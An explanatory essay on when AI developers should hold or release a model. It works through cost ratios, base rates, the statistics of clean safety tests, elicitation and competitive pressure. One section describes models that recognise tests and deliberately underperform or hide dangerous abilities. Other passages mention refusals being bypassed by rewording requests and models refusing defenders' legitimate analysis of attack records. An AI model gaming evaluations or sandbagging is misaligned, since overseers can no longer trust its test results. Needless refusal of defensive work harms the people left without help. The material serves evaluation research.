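As the test improves from useless to fairly good, misses increase. A developer with no useful test holds every system and so misses no dangerous ones. Once it can tell the systems apart to some extent, it starts releasing some, and a few of those are dangerous. Kaivanto and Steel show more generally that, unless the two errors are equally costly after weighting by base rates, one error rate rises at first as a very weak test improves. A rise in misses after testing improves therefore doesn't prove that the developer has become careless.

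Kaivanto also uses the model to explain regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms try a new product on a limited scale for a limited time, usually about six months. The limits reduce the harm a dangerous product can do, which keeps L in the amber range while the regulator learns more about the product and the costs. In 2024, for example, the UK's medicines regulator set up a sandbox called AI Airlock for AI medical devices.

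He thinks general-purpose AI models are unsuited to sandboxes. The regulator of a medical device can list its uses and estimate what each error would cost. A general-purpose model has an open-ended set of uses, some of them malicious, and it can spread across borders if people can run it on their own computers. Nobody can list all the possible interventions and their error costs, so the regulator cannot tell whether the cost ratio is in the amber range. He concludes that if sandboxes do work for such models, it must be for reasons outside his theory.

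The objection is serious, but if nobody can estimate the error costs of a small trial, nobody can estimate them for a full release either, and the developer still has to choose between holding and releasing. A partial remedy would be to apply the rule to one danger at a time, such as help with biological weapons, so that people can at least argue about the cost of a miss. Limiting the number of users should also reduce many of the possible harms, including ones that nobody has listed, though it would do little about a harm that takes only one malicious user.

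### Infinite and very large costs

Some people hold what psychologists call "protected values", things they will not trade for any amount of something else. Kaivanto's example is a person for whom no economic gain could justify the extinction of a single species. In the formula, refusing such a trade amounts to giving a miss an infinite cost.

If L is infinite, p* is zero. The developer has to hold every system, as it would with a cap of zero on misses, and has no reason to test. The rule also stops distinguishing between levels of risk. A system with a 50% chance of causing the harm and one with a one-in-a-billion chance both have an infinite expected cost of release, so reducing the risk has no value unless the developer removes it completely.

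The rule gives no answer if a false alarm could also have an infinite cost. Someone might argue, for example, that the system could help prevent a pandemic, and that the lives saved would have infinite value too. Releasing the system and stopping it would then both have infinite expected costs. Kaivanto points out that protected values violate the continuity axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected-utility theory. Roughly, the axiom is that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth accepting for a better chance of a good one. He argues that the strong versions of both principles violate this axiom, which is why they conflict and the weak versions do not.

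A similar problem would arise at the other end if a false alarm did no harm, because L would again be infinite. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* notes that the threshold formula works only if needless treatment does some harm, and adds that every real treatment does. Every real hold on a release also does some harm, even if it is only a few weeks' delay.

A finite L doesn't cause these problems, however large it is. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the stopping probability is about one in a million. That is extremely strict, but a developer could in principle meet it with a low enough base rate or strong enough evidence. Starting from a base rate of 5%, the evidence would have to reduce the odds of danger by a factor of more than 50,000. The best cut-off depends on the logarithm of L, so it changes more slowly than L does. Each tenfold increase in L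 lowers the cut-off by about 1.1 standard deviations if d′ is 2.12, as in the running example.

Kaivanto applies the same reasoning to the idea that regulators should ignore any risk below some fixed probability. Whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on the costs. One chance in 10,000 would be far below the bar if L were 100, but far above it if L were a million.

### Reading a bar backwards

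By the same formula, someone who holds back a system whenever the probability of danger is above p* is acting as if L were (1 − p*)/p*.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* reports that many physicians would give blood thinners at a 5% to 10% chance of a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) if the patient were allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. They are acting as if leaving a real clot untreated were between 9 and 19 times as bad as treating someone who has none. Kaivanto cites an estimate that the legal standard "beyond a reasonable doubt" corresponds to a probability above 99%. A regulator who required that much proof of danger before stopping a release would be treating a false alarm as more than 99 times as bad as a missed danger.

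L is harder to infer from a cut-off on a test score, because the calculation also requires the base rate and the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the cut-off. L is then the odds of safety divided by that likelihood ratio. In the running example, with bell-curve scores, the likelihood ratio at the original cut-off is about 0.63. If 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, that cut-off is right for an L of about 30. If 500 were dangerous, it would be right for an L of about 1.6, and if 5 were, an L of about 317.

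Kaivanto and Steel work out how bad a false alarm must be, relative to a miss, to justify the scientific convention of a 5% type I error rate. For a test with a d′ of 2, the likelihood ratio at the cut-off that gives this rate is 3.63. If a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false before the test, the convention makes sense only if a false alarm is 3.63 times as bad as a miss. If 19 out of 20 such hypotheses are false, as in the running example, it implies instead that a miss is about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. A strict level can therefore be right even where misses are much worse than false alarms, if nearly all the hypotheses are false. Critics who call 5% too strict in all such cases overlook this. Kaivanto and Steel don't claim that anybody chose 5% for these reasons, and people may follow it only out of habit.

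Their tuberculosis example shows how much the base rate matters. In 1971 Lusted questioned physicians and arrived at a cost ratio that corresponds to an L of 400. Kaivanto and Steel apply it to three places with different rates of the disease, assuming a test with a d′ of 1:

| Place | Base rate | Critical likelihood ratio | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 5.00 | 1.6% | 13.6% |
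| Romania | 0.12% | 2.12 | 10.3% | 40.1% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 0.28 | 78.0% | 96.4% |

A doctor using this test who considers a miss 400 times as bad as a false alarm should accept missing 86% of American cases. The disease is so rare in the United States that catching more would cause a very large number of false alarms. The best false-alarm rate is almost fifty times as high in Zambia, even when the doctor weighs the two errors the same way.

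Kaivanto and Steel seem to overstate their case when they conclude that the base rate affects the cut-off much more than the costs do. For rare dangers, multiplying the base rate by ten moves the cut-off almost exactly as far as multiplying L by ten. A base rate close enough to zero can outweigh any particular set of costs, but an extreme enough L can also outweigh a moderate base rate. The table better supports the conclusion that nobody can judge a cut-off from the costs alone.

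Reading backwards can also show that a bar no longer suits the cases it applies to. Kaivanto and Steel cite a finding that tuberculosis was 15 times as common in Rio de Janeiro's state prisons as in the surrounding population. If doctors used the American cut-off from the table for a group with 15 times the American base rate, the implied L would drop from 400 to about 27, as if a missed case mattered far less in that group. Similarly, if each generation of AI models is more capable than the last, the base rate of danger probably rises, and a developer who keeps the old cut-off could accidentally treat each miss as less serious than before.

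We can't tell from the implied L whose costs it reflects. Lusted's questions covered the physicians' self-esteem, fees and reputation as well as the value of a correct diagnosis to the patient and to society. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) uses made-up numbers to show how far such interests can shift a decision. In its example, a clinic is considering an AI system that helps read scans for cancer. Judged only by how many diagnoses are right and wrong, the system more than doubles the expected value per patient, from 0.18 to 0.40. But the clinic also expects blame. A cancer it misses because of the AI counts as −30, with an 80% chance that a review uncovers the reason. A cancer it finds only thanks to the AI counts as +5, with a 1% chance that anyone notices. These and two smaller effects lower the value to the clinic to 0.15, so it does better to refuse a system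 that would help its patients. An outsider who knew only of the refusal might conclude that the clinic thought the system was dangerous.

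## How much can a clean safety test show?

In the running example, a clean result divides the odds of danger by eight, but that figure comes from assumed error rates. A real developer usually has only a count, such as no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and has to work out how far it should lower the probability of danger.

How much a clean safety test shows depends on how likely a dangerous system was to fail it. Suppose a dangerous system would pass 95% of the time and a safe one would always pass. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, so it lowers the odds that the system is dangerous by only 5%.

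### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of a certain kind of prompt (its harm rate), and the prompts are independent, so that the result of one is no guide to the result of the next. The chance of no harmful answers to n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that still fits reasonably well with a clean sheet, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

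p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. If none of 300 patients has a bad reaction to a drug, the true rate of bad reactions could still be as high as about 1%.

The rule of three gives a slightly high upper limit for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false detections among 20 components. The exact upper limit is 13.9%, compared with 15% under the rule of three. The protocol passed because this limit was below the 20% tolerance set in advance. Reporting the limit is better than reporting only "no false detections", because it shows that 20 trials can't rule out a false detection rate of up to 13.9%.

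The 95% means that if the harm rate were above the limit, a test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no harm. It does not mean that the harm rate is 95% likely to be below the limit, which would depend on the prior. The limit may also be too high to reassure anyone. No harm in 520 prompts gives a limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174, and a determined user can easily send that many prompts.

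### From a cost ratio to a number of prompts

A limit on the harm rate doesn't tell a developer whether to release. Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs makes that connection in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from July 2026. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.)

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model's risk is too high and its harm rate is p. Under the other, its risk is acceptable and its harm rate is half of p, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is then:

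likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the ratio is 0.07 if p is 1% and 0.77 if p is 0.1%. A clean result therefore divides the odds of danger by about 14 in the first case but by only 1.3 in the second, because even the more dangerous model would probably pass when harm is that rare.

A developer should release only if the odds of danger after the test are at most 1 to L. The likelihood ratio must therefore be at most 1/(L × the odds of danger before the test). Solving for n gives the number of prompts needed, all of which must come back clean. The second column below has Kaur's figures, which are arithmetically correct. The other two apply the same formula to a higher cost ratio and to the running example's 5% base rate.

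| Harm rate (p) | L = 100, even odds | L = 1,000, even odds | L = 100, 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 1,372 | 330 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 13,806 | 3,319 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 138,145 | 33,213 |

Judging a miss to be ten times worse raises the number of prompts needed by only 50%, while testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. So for rare harms, there may be no test of a practical size that would satisfy any of the people who disagree about how bad a miss is (L).

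Existing tests are small by this standard. The largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would give no harmful responses on it 12% of the time. On a test the size of AdvBench, that would happen 59% of the time. Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is even harder. Kaur estimates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

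Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the test in the second column would need 921,028 prompts. Kaur argues that for harms that rare, developers should stop building larger sets of prompts and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Kaur assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them, and says that there are few published estimates for leading models. About half as many prompts would be enough if we assumed that an acceptable model never gave a harmful answer. A cost ratio of 100 is also odd for two models whose harm rates differ by a factor of two. Unless some threshold lies between them, the worse model should do about twice as much harm, so releasing it can hardly be a disaster if releasing the other is fine. The figures are best read as a guide to how quickly the required number of prompts grows.

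### A clean sheet against one failure

Kaur also reports that a test with no harmful answers can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts and p at 1%, the clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

We would expect about five harmful answers to 520 prompts from the more dangerous model and between two and three from the safer one. Even a single harmful answer favours the safer hypothesis, because it is fewer than we would expect from either model. It divides the odds of danger by about 7, while no harmful answers would divide them by about 14.

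With 520 prompts, a clean test outweighs a harmful answer that points towards danger only in a narrow range, when p is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, one harmful answer is the stronger evidence, and above it, one harmful answer no longer raises the odds of danger. When p is 1 in 10,000, one harmful answer carries nearly 26 times as much evidence as a clean test.

Even then, one failure can at most double the odds that a model is dangerous, because Kaur's dangerous model is only twice as harmful as the safe one. By contrast, one reproducible success nearly settles whether a model can do something at all. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such a success as a lower bound on a system's abilities, since it doesn't show how much more the system can do.

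### Prompts that are not independent

These calculations all count each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. But people who write tests often reword a small number of templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about 153 independent ones. The upper limit on the harm rate then rises from 0.57% to about 2%. (Kaur calls this a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.)

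*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) gives a real example, though not one about danger. The study re-ran coding agents' solutions under an offline policy, and none lost its verdict. For one group of solutions, the 95% upper limit on the loss rate is 4.95% if every solution counts as independent. But these solutions came from only 25 tasks, and if only the tasks are independent, the limit on the share of tasks affected is 11.29%. Some of the solutions drawn could not be evaluated. Counting 13 of those as losses raises the first limit to 27.17%, so a clean result can also depend on which trials the tester left out.

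Developers' reports don't always contain enough information to make these corrections. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Users receive responses, so they would care about the rate of harm per response. In a preliminary review of nine developers' reports from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one measure with both an exact count of harms and an exact number of trials.

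### Concluding that an ability is absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start from the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, meaning it succeeds at a dangerous task at or above some threshold rate. They report that several widely cited evaluations were too small to show that a dangerous capability was absent, given the thresholds implied by the claims people based on them.

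By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300 independent trials without a success (299 exactly) to show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below a threshold of 1%. Fifty clean trials aren't enough, because the upper limit would still be 5.8%. Even a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time, which is below the threshold, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a success. A developer who wants to allow for one success needs 473 trials, and more to allow for two.

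Testing for several abilities creates more chances to make a false claim. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply standard corrections for this. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of claims. With ten abilities, the error rate for each claim falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the number of trials needed for each ability rises from 299 to 528. This correction is right for a developer who wants to publish ten separate claims of absence, but it isn't necessary for one who will release only if all ten tests are clean, since a model with any one of the abilities would be released only if the test for that ability came back clean.

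In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) present a mathematical model of safety tests. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and give the tests a sensitivity at each level. They estimate how dangerous a system is by the highest level at which any test detects danger. This estimate can be too low but never too high, because they assume that no test detects danger above the system's true level.

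The chance of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold then depends on how sensitive the tests are between the threshold and the system's true level:

detection rate = 1 − e^(−S)

S is the sensitivity added up over that range. If sensitivity is 1 per unit of danger, a system one unit past the threshold has a 63% chance of detection, and a system three units past it has a 95% chance. (This is the same 3 as in the rule of three.) A system that has only just crossed the threshold will almost certainly pass. If nobody has built tests for the levels just above the threshold, S stays at zero across that gap, and the system can become more dangerous for some time without warning.

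Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current estimate of what systems can do and tests for more severe dangers. Their simulations point to competition between developers and uncertainty about how fast abilities will grow as the main causes of late detection. The simulations use a single scale, which is a big simplification because a system can be good at hacking and poor at biology.

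### Why a dangerous system might pass

More trials can't help if the test is bad at bringing out the danger. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, for example by writing better prompts, training the model further or adding scaffolding (software that lets it use tools and work through many steps). CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the older example of GPT-4, which seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers gave it suitable scaffolding. The post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that leading developers underestimate their models because their elicitation is too weak.

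Kaur's formula can take this into account by replacing the harm rate with the chance that a testing procedure gets harm out of a dangerous model and the chance that it gets harm out of an acceptable one. Suppose a skilled team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of 9, the same as after about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team succeeds against 90% of both kinds, its failure provides no evidence. One campaign by one team counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because the team learns from each attempt before making the next.

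Testers cannot directly observe the worst harms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, explains that nobody can check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI, but testers can check whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks the reasoning into four steps: choosing a measure of risk, building a similar task, eliciting the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolating back to the risk. The statistics of clean results apply only to performance on that task, so running more trials does not reduce an error in the extrapolation.

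*Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers must show a large margin of safety, because later improvements in scaffolding could make a released model dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks that arguing a system is unable to cause harm can be sufficient when its abilities are low enough, but that confidence in this argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

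The test prompts may also differ from those the model will receive after release, a weakness shared by the risk budgets for filters. If a model is harmless in English but harmful in another language, it will pass any number of tests in English. Kaur notes that attackers have got past models' refusals by putting requests in the past tense, in code or in other languages.

Kaur compared two sets of test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference alone is a weak criticism of the tests, since malicious requests should look different from ordinary conversation. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

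### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. This undermines the evidence more than a weak attack or an unrepresentative prompt does, because it can change the model's behaviour in the same way across the whole test.

Suppose there is a probability *a* that a dangerous model recognises the test and then passes as often as a safe one would. The likelihood ratio of a clean result becomes:

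*a* + (1 − *a*) × (likelihood ratio without recognition)

If *a* is 10%, the ratio in the running example rises from 0.125 to about 0.21, and the probability of danger after a clean result rises from 0.65% to 1.1%. That is above the 0.99% bar for an L of 100, so the developer should hold a system that it would otherwise have released. An *a* of about 7% is enough to change the decision.

The likelihood ratio can't fall below *a*, however many prompts the developer adds. At even odds and an L of 100, the developer needs a ratio of 0.01. The 915 clean prompts in Kaur's calculation would achieve that if *a* were zero, but if *a* is 2%, no number of prompts will. Kaur makes a similar point in terms of information theory. If a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is under test, that strategy limits how much all the observations together can reveal. Recognition that varies from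 prompt to prompt is less damaging, because each added prompt is another chance for the model to miss the test and slip.

Van der Weij and colleagues, whom Kaur cites, showed that language models can deliberately do badly on evaluations. Their result makes it unsafe to assume *a* is zero, but it doesn't give a value of *a* for any particular model about to be released. The rate at which a model says it is being tested wouldn't give that value either, because a model can recognise a test and behave no differently, or change its behaviour without mentioning the test.

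The same difficulty arises without any intention to deceive. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, examines models whose behaviour depends on hidden context, when testers can see only inputs and outputs. If a model is harmful only in a context that never comes up in testing, it gives the same results as a safe one, so a clean test result has a likelihood ratio of 1.

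### Testing the test

A developer can check directly whether a test would catch a dangerous model by running it on one. Laboratory scientists call this a positive control. The developer might remove a model's safeguards, or train it on dangerous material in a secure setting, confirm that it has the dangerous ability, and then give it the same test as the model under review. If the test doesn't flag the control, a clean result for the model under review is very weak evidence that it is safe.

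The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists appropriate controls and baselines among the requirements for a valid assessment. Kaur writes that developers routinely build suitable reference models but that almost none report how often their tests catch them. Kaur argues that nobody can weigh a clean result without that figure. Developers also need negative controls, which are models they have good reason to think are safe, to find out how often those models pass.

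The rule of three also applies to controls. If a test catches every one of 29 independent dangerous models, the developer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 10%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take 299 such models. Running the test 299 times on one model is much easier, but it shows only how reliably the test catches that model.

A control can also mislead if it doesn't behave like the model under review. A test may catch a model trained to be openly harmful every time and still miss one that recognises tests and hides its ability. Kaur warns that such a control makes a clean result seem more reassuring than it is. A developer could instead train the control to fail dangerous tasks unless the prompt contains a secret password, then ask testers who don't know the password to recover the ability. That would be a harder and more relevant trial of the test, though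 a model that learned to hide its abilities in some other way might still hide them better than the control does.

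## What does each error cost?

The calculations so far have assumed a value for the cost ratio, L. Estimating it requires listing the costs of each error and who bears them.

| Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| **False alarm** | |
| Benefits that users go without during the hold | Everyone |
| Lost defensive uses, such as finding and fixing software flaws | Everyone |
| Lost revenue | The developer |
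| Ground lost to rivals | The developer, and everyone else if the rivals are less careful |
| **Miss** | |
| Deaths, injuries and damage | Mostly outsiders, though the developer may have to pay compensation |
| Loss of control over the system | Everyone |
| Lost trust | The developer and the rest of its industry |

False alarms can block defensive uses of AI, which are easy to overlook. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyse records of the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with a model they could run on the company's own computers. The false alarm in this case came from a request filter, but withholding a whole model can also deprive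 defenders of it.

How far a delay sets a laboratory behind its rivals depends on how AI is progressing. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of Ord's views, explains that a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind if progress is steady. If AI begins to speed up its own development, the first laboratory to reach that point could get many years ahead of the others. A short hold just before then could therefore leave a laboratory years behind.

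False alarms can also reduce trust. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that if a pause in AI development comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause later, when it would help.

In the simplest case, a miss does damage D, and a hold costs b in lost benefits for each of the t months it lasts:

L = D / (bt)

Suppose a miss would do as much harm as the system does good in 1,000 months, and a hold lasts six months. L is then 1,000/6, or about 167. In the running example, a developer should hold a system even after a clean test result if L is above 152, so it should hold this one. If preventing the same harm took a two-year hold, L would be only about 42.

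### The developer's costs and everyone else's

A developer that counts only its own gains and losses gets a different L, because it pays for only part of the damage and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it would pay for 2% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, and keep 20% of the benefits as revenue. Its L is then (2% × 1,000) / (20% × 6), or about 17. The developer would do best to release a system that passed the test, even though society would do best to hold it back.

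A developer can also hold back too much. If it keeps 2% of the benefits and expects to pay for 20% of the damage, its L is about 1,670, and it would act like the clinic that refused a helpful AI system because it feared blame.

Commey sees commercial reasons for both mistakes. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers profits from keeping the model's weights private (the weights are the numbers someone would need to run a copy). It profits whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer, so it may restrict the model more than is good for society. Another company may publish its weights to win users or undercut a competitor, while strangers are the ones harmed by any misuse.

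Lost revenue is a poor measure of what a false alarm costs society. If customers switch to a rival's equally good product during a hold, the developer loses revenue but the customers lose very little. Counting all of that revenue as a social cost makes L too low.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, tries to weigh the benefits of AI as a whole against the chance that it causes human extinction. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a fixed annual risk of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as:

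annual extinction risk × value of a year of life < annual growth

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the United States he puts it at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. An extinction risk of 1% a year therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. A risk of 2% a year costs 12%, so society should stop immediately. (Jones says that both risks are made up.)

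Even at an extinction risk of 1% a year, society should eventually stop using AI, because a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption as people get richer. How soon depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should stop after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times as high and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit however high consumption gets, and society should stop after 4.5 years, when the accumulated risk is 4%.

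Jones's second model has a single extinction risk, which society takes when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

These limits are stopping probabilities, so we can convert them into values of L. If γ is 2, L is about 19 when AI brings only growth and about 2.4 when it also halves the death rate. Medical gains matter so much because, as Jones puts it, they are in the same units as extinction. In his model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Anyone using these results therefore has to decide first whether AI will make people live longer or only make them richer.

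### Never, or six months later?

Bostrom assumes much larger medical gains and counts only the interests of people alive now. He supposes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities). With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old at every age and could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

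That figure depends largely on the 1,400 years. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a limit of 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the limit under Bostrom's formula falls from 97% to about 44%.

A limit of 97% means an L of about 0.03, which makes a false alarm 34 times as bad as killing everyone. The ratio is so extreme because the model's only options are to launch now or never, so a false alarm deprives the average person of 1,360 years of life.

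A developer can usually delay a release. On Bostrom's assumptions, a six-month delay gives the average person about a 1.2% chance of dying before the launch, which lowers their life expectancy by about 17 years. Suppose that six more months of work would make a dangerous system safe. Launching it now would then lower the average person's life expectancy by about 1,383 years, so L is about 82 and the stopping probability is 1.2%. If the six months would only halve the risk, L is about 41.

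The same assumptions about medicine and the value of life therefore give a bar of 97% or 1.2%, depending on what a hold means. Discounting at 3% hardly changes the 1.2% figure, because it reduces both costs by nearly the same proportion.

Bostrom also calculates how long to wait when safety work gradually reduces the risk. Without discounting, if the risk halves every year, it is best to wait 2.6 years when it starts at 20% and about seven months when it starts at 5%. But if safety work achieves nothing, even a 95% risk is worth taking immediately, because more people die of other causes during the wait. He expects safety work to progress fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it, so he thinks a brief pause would do the most good then.

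He points out that old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. If a six-month delay would remove the danger, L is about 10 for someone with five years left to live and about 125 for someone with 60 years left. So even people who agree on all the facts and consider only their own survival can disagree about the bar.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic complained that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and that people will still quote it as a reason to speed up. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this way of counting as the whole of ethics, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

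### Counting future generations

For people alive today, the main risk of waiting is that they will die before the benefits arrive. Humanity can wait much longer. If the lives of future generations count as much as ours, the main risk is that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity in the meantime.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against the other risks that build up before launch. As Bostrom summarises the model, the best time to launch is when safety work stops reducing the risk from AI faster than the other risks build up. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The model also implies that selfish people who want to survive should accept even higher risks.

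To compare this with Bostrom's figures, suppose for illustration that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. Humanity then loses 0.05% of its expected future from a six-month delay, and all of it from releasing a system that causes extinction. If the delay would remove the danger, L is about 2,000, compared with 82 for people alive now. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper similarly concluded that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

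Caring more about the distant future does not always lead to caution, though. Jones gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%. When γ is 2 and AI makes consumption infinite immediately, this change lowers the highest acceptable extinction risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because an enormous number of future people would live longer.

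That last result again depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. Future generations would lose very little from a delay if they could have the same longer lives after it. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until the risk cannot be reduced any further. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds safety progress during a pause. After a 2025 correction to its code, it recommends a pause for some of the values tested.

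### If a rival will release anyway

A developer may argue that holding back a dangerous system achieves little if a rival will soon release one like it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes a broader version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that stopping or pausing the development of AI is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first.

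If there is a probability r that a rival will cause the same damage regardless, a hold prevents only the remaining share:

L = D(1 − r) / (bt)

With D at 1,000, b at 1 and t at 6, L falls from 167 to 33 as r rises from 0 to 0.8. In the running example, this changes the right decision after a clean test from hold to release. An r of about 9% is already enough to bring L below 152. (The developer should still hold a system that the test flags, since that requires only an L above about 4.2.)

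The formula holds only if the rival replaces none of the benefits, and a rival with a similar system would probably replace many of them. If it supplied 80% of the benefits during the hold, a false alarm would cost 1.2 instead of 6, and L would return to 167. The developer might still lose a lot of money to the rival, but that is a private cost. A developer will get too low a value for L if it counts the harm a rival would do anyway but ignores the good the rival would do.

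Using one r for every kind of attacker is also misleading. Commey points out that a state or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal a model or find a foreign substitute, while casual criminals may have no access until someone releases a model publicly. So r could be close to 0 for casual criminals even if it is close to 1 for a hostile state. For example, a hold could then prevent most of the fraud a model would enable but very little of the espionage.

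Evidence on r is scarce. Commey cites a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that on cybersecurity tasks, the leading open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) match closed models released four to seven months earlier. A six-month hold could end after a comparable open model has appeared. But this lag doesn't measure how long any particular attacker would take to get a substitute and use it.

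The most important reply is that r depends partly on what the developer does. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous system, and each thinks holding its own back would be pointless because the other four will release theirs. All five release, and each can say afterwards that it was right about the others. If one had publicly held its system back and explained why, some of the others might have done the same.

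Bostrom considers a leading developer that gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. He thinks a competitor that catches up might agree to pause too, perhaps with encouragement from its government, if the reasons are clear and strong enough. But he expects the pause to end as more competitors catch up. He adds that the leaders are now only a few months ahead, which leaves little room for such a pause.

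Amodei also believes that a company can influence its rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. Anthropic also committed on its own to working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and a later White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. This is an interested party's account, and the order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic's example caused the accord. Copying a rival's safety practice is also easier than giving up a profitable release.

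In the example, suppose r is 0.8 if the rival ignores the hold, and the hold has a 50% chance of persuading the rival to stop too. Then r is 0.4 and L is 100 instead of 33. This doesn't change the decision after the clean test, but it would change the decision for a system with a 2% chance of being dangerous. A hold could also lead to more damage than letting the more careful developer go ahead. Bostrom warns that a pause may move development to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries.

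### Giving defenders a head start

Two papers from 2026 model options between holding a system and releasing it to everyone. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory decides how many weeks defenders can use a new model before attackers get it. The two sides then race over the same software flaws for 48 weeks. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to finish installing it.

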